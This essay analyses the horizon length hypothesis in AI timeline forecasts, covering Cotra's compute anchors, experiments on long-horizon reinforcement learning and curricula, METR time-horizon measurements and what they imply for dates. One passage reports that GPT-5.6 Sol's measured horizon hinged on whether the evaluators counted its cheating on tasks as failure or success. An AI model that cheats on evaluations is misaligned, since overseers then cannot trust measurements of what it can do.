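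These inherited errors are a bias, and more data doesn't average a bias away as it does noise. The experiments therefore show that training failed, not that longer horizons need proportionally more data. Using shorter subtasks partly fixed the failure. Park and colleagues' method SHARSA, which chooses intermediate goals and then learns to reach them, was the only one to make real progress on all four tasks, though it didn't master them all. In the essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, Park adds that most such techniques reduce the problem only by a constant factor. Policy gradients have much less of this bias but more variance, so the finding may not apply to the methods that developers mostly use for language models.

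### Long tasks for language models

Language models have a different problem when they are rewarded only at the end of a task. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes a five-step task in about a third of its attempts but a 50-step task only about once in 70,000. Nearly all attempts at the longer task fail, so the model learns almost nothing from them.

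Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) measured this in *h1* by chaining school mathematics problems so that each answer feeds into the next problem, and rewarding only the final answer. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on chains of up to five problems. The table shows the percentage of chains it solved.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 5 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
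| None beyond the starting model | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 3.6 |
| Only chains of five | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 1.5 |
| Random mix of lengths | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Curriculum, from one problem up to five | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 9.8 |

Training directly on the longest chains, with the same compute as the curriculum, made the model worse at them. In a simplified mathematical model of the task, Motwani and colleagues prove that direct training needs a batch that grows exponentially with the horizon, while each stage of a curriculum needs a batch that grows linearly with it. There are as many stages as steps, so if each stage takes a similar number of updates, the total number of chains grows roughly as the square of the horizon, which is much slower than exponential growth but faster than proportional growth. In another experiment, curricula with more short chains and fewer long ones reached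 similar accuracy but used more compute overall.

In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied only the length of a task, keeping the decision rules and reasoning the same. Their tasks included Sudoku, in which the number of empty cells sets the horizon. Their main model had 1.7 billion parameters, according to labindex's *horizon length*, an online summary. Greater length alone destabilised training. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), another summary, describes performance collapsing on the longer puzzles. One reason is that when a model fails at step 50, the algorithm penalises all 50 steps, including the correct ones.

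Training recovered when Kim and colleagues let the model fill several cells in one turn, or rewarded it for completing parts of the puzzle. This is evidence that shorter subtasks can remove the failure, but it doesn't show how fast training requirements grow with task length. Two other papers measure the savings from similar changes. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* splits attempts at milestones and gives credit for partial progress. On long tasks in a simulated household, this raised the success rate from 53.5% to 92.9% and the share of samples that training could effectively use from 23.7% to 82.0%. In *Act More, Decide Less* (2026), a method that bundles actions matched the best competing method with 26.6% of the training steps. The gain in usable samples and the reduction in training steps are each a factor of three to four. That is small compared with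 the seven orders of magnitude between Cotra's short and long paths, but these tasks are also far shorter than anything on her long path.

How much long-horizon training is needed depends on whether skills learned on short tasks carry over. According to WisPaper, Kim and colleagues' model trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells and could then solve puzzles with 45. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) reports much weaker transfer. A model of similar size, trained to imitate correct examples of four-step tasks, completed all of those tasks but only 25% of eight-step tasks and no sixteen-step ones. Even when given a correct history at each step, it chose the right action only 50.4% of the time on the sixteen-step tasks, so accumulated errors don't fully explain the failures. Training directly on tasks of the target length improved results. Imitation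 may transfer less well than reinforcement learning, but this model, at least, still needed some long-horizon training.

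## What the findings change in estimates of AI timelines

The commenter on *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* who read Villalobos's graph as allowing exponents from 0.3 to 1.6 also estimated how that range would affect a forecast. They recalled Cotra's median training requirement as about 10^35 FLOP, which they split into 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, 10^5 subjective seconds per data point, and 10^14 data points. They estimated that lowering the exponent from 0.8 to 0.3 would cut the data to about 10^7 points, and raising it to 1.6 would increase it to about 10^24. They concluded that the training requirement was uncertain by something like 15 orders of magnitude, but warned that this was mental arithmetic and might be wrong.

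The commenter's calculation overstates the range of data requirements because it scales the data as if the power law started from a model with a single parameter. An error in the exponent then builds up over the whole span from one parameter to 10^14 or more. But researchers have trained models with about 10^11 parameters and know roughly how much data such models need. If the law starts there, a forecaster has to extend it by only four orders of magnitude to reach 10^15 parameters. Exponents of 0.3 and 1.6 then give data requirements that differ by 4 × 1.3 = 5.2 orders of magnitude. For Cotra's median model, with 3 × 10^14 parameters, the difference is about 4.5 orders of magnitude.

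Most of that range isn't credible for text either. Using Chinchilla's 1 instead of Cotra's 0.8 makes a difference of about a factor of five at her median model size. The horizon length is a much larger source of uncertainty, since Cotra lets it vary over nine orders of magnitude, and Villalobos's reply concentrated on it.

### What leaning towards short horizons does

Villalobos advised forecasters to keep a broad distribution over horizons, perhaps leaning towards short ones. Forecasters can estimate how much this would matter from Cotra's weights, which are 20% on short horizons, 30% on medium and 15% on long. Without her other anchors, these weights give a median horizon of about five hours.

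Swapping the weights on short and medium horizons lowers the median horizon to about 40 minutes and the median training requirement by 0.9 orders of magnitude. Moving all the weight on long horizons to short ones lowers the median horizon to about ten minutes and the requirement by 1.5 orders of magnitude. So a forecaster can follow the advice without changing the median requirement very much, while putting all the weight on one of the three ranges has a far larger effect.

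### Converting the horizon into years

The effect on the date depends on how quickly effective compute grows. Effective compute is the computation available for a training run, adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it. In his 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander takes two growth rates from a 2025 report card by John Crox. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published an updated version of her model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year. Epoch's data put the figure at 10.7, because computation grew 3.6 times a year and algorithms became 3.0 times more efficient. (The two figures of 3.6 measure different things.)

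At 3.6 times a year, five orders of magnitude take about nine years. At 10.7 times a year, they take about five.

Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 imply slower growth than either rate. If spending doubles every two years, and the price of computation and the amount of it that algorithms need for a given result each halve every two and a half years, effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. The 3.6 figure probably reflects the faster rise in spending that she expected before 2025.

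The table gives the year in which effective compute would reach each path's median requirement, assuming it grows at a constant rate from about 10^23 FLOP in 2020.

| Path | Requirement | At 2.5 times a year | At 3.6 times a year | At 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10^31 FLOP | 2040 | 2034 | 2028 |
| Medium | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 2049 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long | 10^38 FLOP | 2058 | 2047 | 2035 |

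This is much cruder than Cotra's model, but the slowest rate puts the medium path at 2049, close to her overall median of about 2050. The gap between the short and long paths shrinks from 18 years at that rate to seven years at the fastest. Constant growth is least plausible in the last column because spending on training can't multiply every year for long.

The experimental results can be converted into years in the same way. In the example based on Hilton and colleagues' toy task, ignoring the fixed part of the data requirement led to an overestimate by a factor of about 100 at very long horizons. An error of that size would delay a forecast by about three and a half years at the rate of 3.6 times a year, and by about two years at the rate of 10.7 times a year.

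### Why Cotra and Kokotajlo favoured short horizons

Cotra had put weight on long horizons largely because of one skill, the ability to learn. To produce a model that can master a difficult game or a new branch of mathematics from scratch, a developer might have to train it on that kind of learning many times. Each attempt would be one data point and would last about as long as a person takes to learn the game or the mathematics.

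In her August 2022 update, Cotra decided the first transformative models probably wouldn't need to learn as efficiently as she had assumed. Automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could speed up work on more capable ones. She thought short-horizon training suited AI research better than most other work, partly because so much code is available to learn from. She also gave weight to a path that takes about as much compute as scaling a language model up to brain size. That path has a horizon of about one second, compared with 32 seconds at the middle of her short-horizon range.

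Ajeya Cotra's median estimate for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2040, and her probability of it arriving by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. She had changed her view of which task a model had to learn, but had seen little evidence that training a model to learn quickly took less computation than she had thought. Her update is therefore weak evidence about whether the horizon length hypothesis is true. Other changes also contributed to it, including a correction to her 2020 price of computation, which had been nearly ten times too high.

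Chinchilla, by contrast, pushed Cotra's forecast later. Cotra fixes the model's size by comparison with the brain, so a higher data exponent means more training data. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters needs 6 × 10^15 tokens. If each token is one data point, that is 300 to 600 times her original median, which adds about five years at a growth rate of 3.6 times per year. A forecaster who instead fixes the level of performance should draw the opposite conclusion, because Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with the same compute, so reaching any given level of performance took less compute than before.

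*AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from 2023, compares the forecasts of Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, named the horizon length hypothesis as one of his main disagreements with Cotra's report. He expected a lot of short-horizon training and a little long-horizon training to be enough, perhaps after a few years of tinkering. For example, he suggested training on 100 trillion data points of predicting the next moment, then on at most 100 million data points from tasks that each last a million seconds (about 12 days).

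If the hypothesis holds for each phase separately, as Villalobos suggested, the short phase takes 10^14 subjective seconds and the long phase takes the same (10^8 tasks × 10^6 seconds). Adding the long phase therefore only doubles the training required. If all 100 trillion data points lasted a million seconds, training would take 10^20 subjective seconds, about half a million times as much as the two phases combined. That difference equals about ten years of growth at 3.6 times per year.

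Kokotajlo's ratio of one long data point to a million short ones was a guess. Later experiments with curricula support the general approach, but they used tasks far too short to test the ratio.

Cotra largely agreed with Kokotajlo. She now saw language models trained on short horizons, plus tinkering, as the default route to transformative AI rather than one of several possibilities. They still disagreed about when AI could do 99% of the jobs people did remotely: Kokotajlo's median estimate was four years away and hers was 13. Cotra expected to need larger models and more tinkering because existing models were poor at learning from examples in a prompt and unusual inputs easily made them fail. Ege Erdil of Epoch, whose median was 40 years, gave a lot of weight to the difficulty of transferring skills between tasks. If skills transfer poorly, developers would have to do more training directly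 on long tasks, so horizon length would still matter to some extent.

### Was the horizon a large error?

Alexander argues in his retrospective that the choice of horizon hardly mattered. He says Cotra's highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the estimate. He adds that the differences between horizons are small compared with the twelve orders of magnitude that AI had to cross, and that the forecast went wrong because it assumed slow algorithmic progress.

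The claim about cancelling is right for the median. The commenter's figure of 10^35 FLOP for the whole forecast is close to the medium path's 3 × 10^34. But the chance of an early date depends heavily on how much weight the short path gets. Alexander criticises the report for giving less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as those now typical.

Cancelling is also no reason to trust the estimates left in the middle. Averaging reduces error when several methods estimate the same number and their mistakes are independent. Cotra's anchors are competing accounts of what training requires, and most of them must be wrong. Errors can also offset one another when a forecaster multiplies several guesses, but only if each guess is fairly good. Five guesses that are each off by a factor of two typically give a product that is off by a factor of four or five. The horizon length could be wrong by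 several orders of magnitude, and an error that large would outweigh the errors in the other inputs.

The comparison with twelve orders of magnitude fails because Cotra's short and long paths are seven orders apart, more than half of twelve. In the table, moving from the medium path to the short one at the 3.6 growth rate brings the date forward by about six years. Correcting the rate to 10.7 on the medium path brings it forward by nearly ten. Alexander is therefore right that growth was the larger error, but the horizon also had a substantial effect.

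He is also right that most of the error in growth came from algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that algorithms improved by about 30% a year, while Epoch's figure is 200%. That difference accounts for a factor of 2.3 of the threefold gap between the growth rates, and faster growth in computation accounts for the remaining factor of 1.3. Cotra had relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, in which the compute needed to match an old image classifier halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, and warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, its estimate moved to 2030.

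These two corrections overlap. A curriculum that replaces long-horizon training with short-horizon training lowers the compute needed for a task, so it also counts as algorithmic progress. A forecaster who assumes short horizons because of such techniques, and then applies a rate of algorithmic progress that already includes them, may count some of the savings twice.

Another uncertain number in the brain comparison is Cotra's estimate that AI was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, which she based on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander relays an objection from David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter on the retrospective, that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they had little to do with the algorithms of 2020.

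### Why METR's time horizon measures something else

Alexander also uses METR's measurements to judge Cotra's horizons. Since models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, he considers the "seconds" anchor ruled out. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that a model is expected to complete half the time. This describes what a finished model can do, not how it was trained. A model could train mostly on predicting the next word and still complete tasks that take people days. Cotra's short path depends on that possibility, so a long time horizon isn't evidence against it.

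The time horizons METR measures for AI models have grown very quickly. In January 2026, the longest was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR published its latest measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

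Individual figures are much less certain than the trend. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR's tasks at the time couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

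Equal multiples of task length don't represent equal gains in ability either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 of METR's tasks. They found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for the models than two-minute tasks, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

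### What growth in task length shows about the hypothesis

The growth in the length of tasks that models can do is strong evidence against the simplest use of the hypothesis, in which a model must train throughout on tasks as long as those it will perform. A 40-hour week is 144,000 seconds, or roughly 600,000 tokens at human reading speed. Suppose each data point were that long, a model needed 20 data points per parameter, as in Chinchilla, and each token took six FLOP per parameter. If computation has grown 3.6 times a year from 10^23 FLOP in 2020, the largest training runs now use about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. That would train a model with only about 1.7 billion parameters, around a hundredth of GPT-3's 175 billion. Developers must therefore have reached week-long tasks mostly by training with much shorter feedback loops.

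The findings are compatible with long-horizon training requiring a lot of compute, because developers may have done very little of it. METR's tasks also tend to provide feedback along the way, such as an error message when a programmer runs a program, so a week-long task can have an effective horizon of minutes.

Effective compute and METR's time horizon have both been growing about tenfold a year, but this is probably a coincidence rather than support for the hypothesis. Under the hypothesis, the two would grow at the same rate if model size stayed fixed and all the extra compute went into longer horizons. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, time horizons grew only about threefold a year before 2024, and Epoch's tenfold figure for effective compute covers part of that period. The post attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, and forecasts a slowdown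 in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute.

The tasks on which models still do badly fit Cotra's broad definition of the horizon fairly well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The article explains that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Cotra counts sparse signals and slow signals as reasons for a long effective horizon. But the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, probably because the task lacks a clear right answer, not because the answer takes a long time to arrive.

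Performance at work also lags behind the benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would be a lag of about a year and a half at the current pace if the two measures grew equally fast, but Naam finds that the gap is widening.

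Forecasters now rely more on measurements like these than on estimates of effective horizon length. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They moved the date earlier because METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had previously given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

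Forecasts built on time horizons are also sensitive to how much easier each doubling of the horizon is than the last. A researcher who co-wrote METR's original time-horizon paper warns that there is little data on this. In the AI Futures Project's timelines model, changing that number can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.
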